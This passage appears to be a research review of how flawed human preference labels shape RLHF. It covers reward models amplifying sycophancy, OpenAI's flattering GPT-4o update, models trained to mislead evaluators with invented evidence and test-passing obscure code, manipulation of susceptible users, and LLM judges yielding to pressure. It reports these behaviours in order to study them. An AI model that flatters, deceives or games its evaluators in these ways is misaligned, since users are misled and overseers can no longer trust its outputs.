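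*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a weaker pattern in Anthropic's dataset and two others, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. Some of the largest differences appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and annotators who prefer agreement in those cases aren't rewarding sycophancy. The study concludes that preference data can push models towards agreement in particular circumstances but do not teach flattery throughout. Even a small average effect may be harmful because training can enlarge it, but the average doesn't show whether the effect occurs when users are wrong.

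Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that don't. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for answers that agree and answers that don't, and Z is the average for all answers. The flattery example gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.4 − 1) / 2.3, or about 0.45, the rise from 20% to 65%. The formula also implies that a model which almost never agrees with a false belief has little to amplify. With the same bonus, a share of 1% would rise only to 7%.

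When training changes the model only slightly, it amplifies agreement only if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. This may not be the case even if annotators favor agreement in most pairs. For example, suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55–45 in nine pairs and the correcting answer 95–5 in a tenth. The nine small score gaps add up to 1.8 in favor of agreement, but the tenth is 2.9 against it, so the reward favors correction on average. Stronger training can reverse this, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many answers with ordinary scores.

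Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

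These experiments show that reward models often favor agreement with a mistake and that optimizing for their scores affects behavior, but they do not identify which labels made the reward models favor agreement. The argument linking the labels to that preference is mathematical and assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model.

The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic when annotators label answers to their own prompts, because annotators reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. If so, Anthropic's 2022 method, in which workers judged answers to their own prompts, would carry a greater risk of sycophancy than OpenAI's, in which contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

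### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that became the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

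The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

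An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.2 from the score of a flattering answer, while users' ratings add 0.4. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the total effect is −0.08. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and both signals stay the same, the effect becomes +0.04. With β at 0.1 and flattery in 20% of the starting model's answers, the first mixture reduces that share to 10% and the second raises it to 27%.

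OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had a small group of users try the model, and compared versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The user test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that the new signal rewarded.

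This is strong evidence that training can make a widely used model sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no tests of the individual changes. Thumbs ratings also come from users who choose when to respond, not from annotators following instructions. OpenAI did not specify what the main reward signal was based on. If it included annotators' labels, those labels may have helped restrain the flattery.

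Training a model on users' approval can also encourage worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simulated user feedback. They warn that a model trained this way has an incentive to manipulate or deceive the users who are susceptible to such tactics.

### More convincing, but not more correct

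Even annotators who want the truth can reward a wrong answer if they have too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model can learn to exploit this. They used reinforcement learning to train models on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote programs. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged whether the answers were correct. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

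| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

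Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. People spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain why they were misled. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

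Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the reading result and found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the original code cut them off so early that, by the researchers' estimate, 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good, and the language model could not get a higher reward by being right.

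Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the model or the prompting also mattered.

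The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

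The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. This probably means that a model learns to persuade when whoever supplies the reward can't check the facts. The shopping chatbot in the study by Liang and colleagues learned from a judge unable to check them, and so would a model trained on labels from annotators with no time to look anything up.

### When annotators want different things

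A single reward model also has to combine the labels of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard reward learning does this by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

For the ideal case of unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score, Halpern and colleagues prove that answers with higher average win rates in the labels get higher scores. This follows because training settles when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the labels, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate.

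*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. The first three rows below give the paper's numbers for how much each group values each length, and the last three rows are derived from them.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
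| Group that wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won, if people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Comparisons won, if people always choose what they value more | 41.7% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but win the most comparisons, and the labels record only which summary each person chose, not how much they cared. Suppose the starting model writes each length equally often and β is 0.1. Training on the average values would reduce medium summaries to about 2% of the output. Training on labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula would raise them to 36%. If people always chose the summary they valued more, training on their labels would make nearly every summary medium.

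The developer may want a compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics object that this rewards blandness. Averaging values is also problematic because it assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's. The practical problem is that developers may adopt the Borda count without realizing that they have chosen a voting rule.

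The rule can also neglect a minority with a strong need. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, low-income students care strongly about information on Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid, but the reward model gives their preference too little weight. Taking a majority vote before training loses even more information. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3–2 vote then counts the same as a 5–0 vote.

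Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four possible answers. The answer that won the Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, and a different answer had the highest average value. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The researchers calculated these results from the survey responses and did not train a chatbot on them.

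### Effects seen in models and effects inferred from labels

There is no comparable evidence from trained language models for most of the faults in earlier sections. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that filtering annotators changes some verdicts on harm, but they did not show that a model trained on the new verdicts behaves differently. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labels collected using different screen layouts and found only modest differences.

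*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes one way flawed labels could affect the trained model. If working conditions put many annotators in a similar state, their labels could shift in the same direction, and the reward model could learn the shift. For example, tired annotators might all choose by length. The paper calls this path plausible, and each step has some support, but existing evidence doesn't establish that a language model has changed in this way.

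A shared shift does this damage only if it also favors some kind of answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting the ratings uniformly gave the reward model benchmark scores between 0.808 and 0.846, close to its score of 0.843 without any shift. Being equally harsh on every answer does little harm to a comparison, but an annotator who is harsh only on answers that contradict the user teaches the model to agree with the user.

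## Which changes improve the labels?

Annotators who click at random, always pick the longer answer, or sincerely enjoy flattery can all produce labels that harm a model, but no single remedy works for all of them. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random clicks. A shared habit, such as picking the longer answer, calls for a different task or better tools for checking answers. If annotators enjoy flattery, the developer has to decide whether its model should flatter people.

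### Changing the task

Ghafouri and colleagues had to search PRISM and PluriHarms for accidental repeats, and they want developers to plan such checks in advance. The first three rows of the table are based on their proposals, and the others are common additions.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items in a later session | Answers with no stable preference behind them | One label per repeat | Shortcuts that people use consistently |
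| Reword some items | Sensitivity to wording | One label each, plus a check that the meaning is the same | Uncertainty about which wording is right |
| Randomize the order of responses and items | Left-right habits and the effects of neighboring items | Almost none | Careless reading |
| Offer "no preference" | Forced choices between equally good answers | Fewer clear comparisons | Annotators who use it to save effort |
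| Ask how strong the preference is | Slight preferences that count as much as firm ones | A few seconds per item | Different uses of the same scale |
| Get several labels per item | Individual mistakes | The full price of each label | Errors that annotators share |

Most of the evidence for these changes shows that they reveal faults, not that they produce a better model. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators scored equivalent content inconsistently when the wording changed slightly. This gives a rough idea of how often wording matters, but doesn't show which wording a developer should use. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing annotators, since consistency checks can't reveal how they interpret the criteria.

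A "no preference" button should discourage non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion), as "don't know" options do in surveys. Dropping the "no preference" responses, as OpenAI did, loses the information that people found the two answers equally good. Counting each one as half a win for each answer would keep it.

In their work on reliability-aware alignment, Huang and colleagues removed the least confident choices from MultiPref and trained a small Llama 3 model on the rest with direct preference optimization. Its win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Dropping weak preferences may help a little, but these results don't establish that it does.

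### What 10,000 labels can buy

Labeling a pair more than once uses labels that could have covered new pairs. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels. Annotators could label 10,000 pairs once each, or label 9,000 pairs, 1,000 of them twice.

| Plan | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, one label each | Average tendencies across the most pairs, but no direct measure of consistency |
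| 9,000 pairs, 1,000 of them twice by the same person | How often people repeat their choice, to within about 3 percentage points |
| 9,000 pairs, 1,000 of them by two people | How often people agree with each other, to within about 3 points |
| 9,000 pairs, 500 of them twice by the same person and 500 by two people | Both rates, to within about 4 points |

The repeated labels only slightly reduce precision elsewhere. If we treat the labels as independent, the margin of error on how often people choose the longer answer rises from 0.98 to at most 1.03 percentage points. If each pair has only one label and the reward model predicts choices badly, the developer can't tell whether the annotators were careless, the answers were close in quality, or people's tastes differed.

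The plan in the last row is the most informative because it measures both how often people repeat their own choices and how often they agree with others. If both rates are 70%, disagreements between people need not reflect any lasting difference between them. If people repeat 95% of their choices but still agree with others only 70% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences in taste, standards or interpretation.

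These figures are more precise for the whole pool than for any one annotator. If 40 annotators share 1,000 repeats, each has only 25, so an individual repeat rate of 70% has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

With two labels per pair, the developer also can't tell whether a 68% repeat rate comes from firm preferences on some pairs and random choices on the rest, or from a moderate preference on every pair. A third label doesn't help, because both explanations predict three matching answers on 52% of pairs. With six labels, the first explanation predicts that all six match on 38% of pairs, and the second predicts 26%. The developer could have the same people label 200 pairs six times and 8,800 pairs once, which again makes 10,000 labels and 9,000 pairs. However, people may remember a pair by its sixth appearance.

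### Checking annotators and paying them for care

Developers can also use repeats to judge individual annotators and pay them for care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with having an expert label some of the same pairs. In their model, an annotator attends to a pair with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

P(agrees with the expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

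P(repeats her own choice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c is large when the annotator and the expert both have clear preferences that match. An attentive annotator changes her answer with probability δ/2.

Suppose an attentive annotator and the expert each pick the generally preferred response 75% of the time, which makes c equal to 0.25. An annotator who attends to every pair will agree with the expert on 62.5% of pairs, and one who attends to 80% of pairs will agree on 60%. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 4,100 expert labels. If attentive people repeat 95% of their choices when they see a pair again, the two annotators will repeat 95% and 86% of theirs, and telling them apart will take only about 110 repeats.

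The comparison depends heavily on how often attentive people repeat their choices. If they repeat only 68% of them, as participants did in the small retest of personalized ChatGPT answers, the developer needs about 1,900 repeats. Using repeats is still a better option than using the expert in this example, but 1,900 is far too many for a routine check.

Expert checks are expensive even with an ideal statistical test. Liu and colleagues estimate that the checks require 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they studied. On the fourth, from Skywork, most preferences were clear and fewer labels were enough. They point out that a company that can afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead.

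They also compare two ways to pay annotators for passing the checks. A threshold scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone who repeats, say, 45 of 50 choices. A linear scheme pays a little for every repeated choice. Luck affects pay under both schemes, so annotators who dislike risk need higher pay to accept them. The threshold scheme makes this worse, because one unlucky mismatch can cost an annotator the whole bonus. Adding checks reduces the developer's loss from not directly observing how careful annotators are. When there are already many checks, quadrupling their number cuts that loss to about a quarter under the linear scheme, but only to slightly less than half under the threshold scheme.

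These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from a trial of the two schemes with paid annotators. The model also treats inattention as random clicking. But an annotator who always chooses the longer answer will repeat every choice and collect the full bonus, so paying for consistency gives annotators a reason to adopt that shortcut.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

A bonus for matching other annotators has a similar weakness, because it rewards guessing what most people will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognizes the species will earn more by typing "lynx", since few others will be as specific. Peer prediction is meant to solve this problem by comparing people's answers so that honest ones earn the most.

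In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons that combines a bonus with a penalty. In a simplified example, an annotator compares responses A and B, one colleague compares A with C, and a second compares B with C. If the annotator chooses A, she gains 10 cents when the first colleague also chose A and loses 10 cents when the second chose B. If she chooses B, she gains 10 cents when the second colleague also chose B and loses 10 cents when the first chose A. If A beats C 62% of the time and B beats C 38% of the time, she gains 2.4 cents on average by choosing A and loses 2.4 cents on average by choosing B.

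This works if a response that usually beats another also does at least as well as the other against any third response, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. The annotator must also treat her own judgment as her best evidence about the others' judgments. If she prefers B but knows that most people prefer A, she earns more by choosing A. The proof that honesty pays best also does not cover annotators who can coordinate on a feature like length. If everyone picks the longer answer, their choices form a perfectly consistent ranking, which pays more on average than honest judgments that vary.

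The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives better protection to people who know they are in the minority. Annotators give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

score = ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted therefore pay best. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

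Suppose annotators know that either 40% or 20% of people find joke A funnier than joke B, and consider the two equally likely. Someone who prefers A will take her own taste as evidence for the 40% figure, and predict that 33% of people prefer A. Someone who prefers B will predict 29%. If everyone else is honest, these two annotators' expected scores are as follows.

| Annotator's real preference | Expected score for answering A | Expected score for answering B |
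|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Under the truth serum, both annotators do best by answering honestly. The one who prefers A should answer A, because she thinks A is probably more popular than annotators predict on average. With a bonus for matching, she should instead answer B, because she expects two thirds of the others to do so.

This works only if there are many annotators who start with the same expectations, learn from their own tastes in the same way, and expect the others to be honest. If everyone already knows exactly how the answers will split, their predictions match the result and neither answer earns more.

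Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and found limited and generally weak evidence that people respond to them as the theory predicts, partly because respondents seldom understand how their answers affect their pay. Respondents can also collude. Lehmann advises against using the schemes in science, policy or business yet, and suggests testing simpler ones. One simple scheme, which suits questions of fact better than questions of taste, pays people for predicting what a team of expert forecasters would say. In a randomized study of 1,284 people, it made their forecasts more accurate.

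Bonuses with a threshold are a problem here too, because honesty may give the best average score without giving the best chance of reaching the cutoff, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. They found that no existing scheme avoids this without strong assumptions, and designed one that provably does when there are only two possible signals. Researchers have also tried peer prediction on language models, which can be scored without understanding the rules. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

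### Giving reliable annotators more weight

Developers who already have their labels can give some annotators more influence than others. Huang and colleagues do this with a method from 1979. The method first uses the votes to estimate which response in each pair is better. It then estimates how often each annotator votes for the better response, the worse one or a tie, and uses those rates to improve the first estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Annotators whose votes fit the final estimates get high reliability scores.

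The researchers drop pairs that the algorithm classes as ties and weight the rest by agreement. For each pair,

s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the weighted votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. The weight in training is ½(tanh(s) + 1) in its basic form. If all annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. A contested pair therefore still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

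The researchers tested this on the "helpfulness" labels in MultiPref, which come from 227 annotators, and in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all ratings in the same position in the record as if they came from one person. The "reliability" of the third annotator may therefore be an average over many people.

| Llama 3 model | Arena-Hard win rate without the method | With the method |
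|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, direct preference optimization | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| HelpSteer2, direct preference optimization | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO lowered the model's score from 36.9%. The weighting produced its largest gain here, but it recovered only most of the loss, so the model still scored lower than before training. Across two language models, two datasets and three training methods, the weighting raised the Arena-Hard score in 10 of 12 comparisons, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Language models judged the answers in these benchmarks, so the gains don't directly show that people liked the answers better.

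Using the inferred labels mattered more than weighting the pairs. In the first comparison in the table, the model scored 45.4% with the inferred labels but no weights, and 42.5% with the weights but ordinary majority labels. The algorithm also classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, instead of 12% of each, so much of the benefit may come from discarding pairs without a clear winner.

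### Better statistics or better questions?

A reliability score can't distinguish careless annotators from those with unusual tastes. Suppose seven of ten annotators always prefer short answers and three always prefer detailed ones. All ten are consistent, but the algorithm assumes that each pair of answers has one true preference, so it will give the three a reliability near zero and treat their votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the short one. Huang and colleagues say that the "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but training on it has much the same effect.

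Filtering out annotators who contradict themselves is safer for minorities, because the three who prefer detail would pass. But it can still remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, so dropping them would make the combined labels harsher. A developer should therefore compare the views of the people a filter removes with those of the people it keeps.

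Some researchers think richer statistical models could handle all these faults by giving each annotator their own error rate or tastes and by allowing for difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these tools exist but argue that different faults need different treatment. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, change the questions that produce constructed preferences, and model disagreement only where people really have different preferences.

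Statistics can't replace a well-designed task, because a statistical model can estimate only the effect of something that varied. For example, it can measure and remove a bias towards the response on the left if each response appeared sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. But if every annotator saw the same misleading question, the model can't estimate how they would have answered a clearer one. Similarly, a model that finds two types of annotator can't show whether they differ in their values or only in how they read the question. Richer models become much more useful once the developer has varied the wording or interviewed annotators.

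Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeats or targeted checks can be informative, in response to the usual objection about cost. They acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum needed to improve the data noticeably.

### Replacing annotators with language models

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or rates responses in place of a person. It doesn't get tired and costs much less. Wu tested fifteen LLM judges with a version of the choice blindness experiment. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

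Some models apparently detected false reports of their choices only because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 choose without giving reasons, its acceptance of false reports rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models detected nearly all false reports with or without reasons. In another condition, Wu reported the choice correctly but explicitly pressured the model to change it. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of accepting the change was 91.4%, so a model may give up its choice even when that choice is reported correctly.

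Those models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Trivial changes, such as asking again or adding random characters to the instructions, altered only 2–9% of verdicts. A single scripted challenge altered 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 32% of GPT-5's on average. When another language model argued with the judges for up to ten turns, 62–91% of their verdicts changed, depending on the task. The study's curves show that about half of the original verdicts still held at the end, so the higher figures may include verdicts that changed and then changed back.

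Most changes were for the worse, partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right answers to change than wrong ones. If it is right on 80% of items and gives in equally often on all of them, it will make four bad changes for every good one. The study also selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, which probably raised the rates. The 2–9% figure is more relevant to ordinary labeling software, which doesn't challenge the judge's answers. Pressure matters more when a judge supervises other models that can dispute its answers.

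Newer models may be better at resisting pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in conversations where a user insisted, begged or flattered. More capable models gave in less often (rank correlations of −0.64 to −0.69). But the models were acting as assistants, so we can't assume they would be equally firm as judges.

### Why copies of one judge are not a panel

Running a judge five times and taking the majority only gives a better estimate of that judge's usual verdict, because the runs share the same training and biases. If a judge is right on 80% of items and gives the same verdict every time, the majority of five runs will also be right on 80%. Five independent judges of equal accuracy would reach 94% by majority vote.

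*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between runs can be misleading. Seven language models labeled the 3,000 tweets from the screen-layout experiment, using 12 versions of the task and three runs of each. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same model and version, 0.76 between versions with the same model, and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human annotators. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and versions.

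Changing the task shifted the models' overall rates more than people's (a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points versus about 3). The human experiment varied different features, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but developers still have reason to try several versions of the task before trusting an LLM judge. Using different models can remove some individual quirks, but not mistakes that the models share.

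People and models may work better together. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that filtering data with language models alone barely improved their reward model, while human filtering helped considerably. They then gave the language models examples of similar pairs that people had already labeled, which raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over filtering without examples. Human filtering still helped more, but adding the examples required no new human labels.

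Human effort alone did not guarantee good data either. Annotators' unaided labels produced a 0.4-point gain, smaller than the difference of up to 0.6 points between the datasets that Skywork compared. The gain with search and AI tools was much larger, which makes it stronger evidence of an improvement. Adding more data did not make up for a lack of checking. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model.

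This division of work also spreads the annotators' mistakes. Skywork trained a separate reward model on the labels that people had checked and used it to help decide which of millions of other pairs to keep. If its small team of annotators shared a preference for a certain kind of answer, the filter would have favored pairs whose labels matched that preference.
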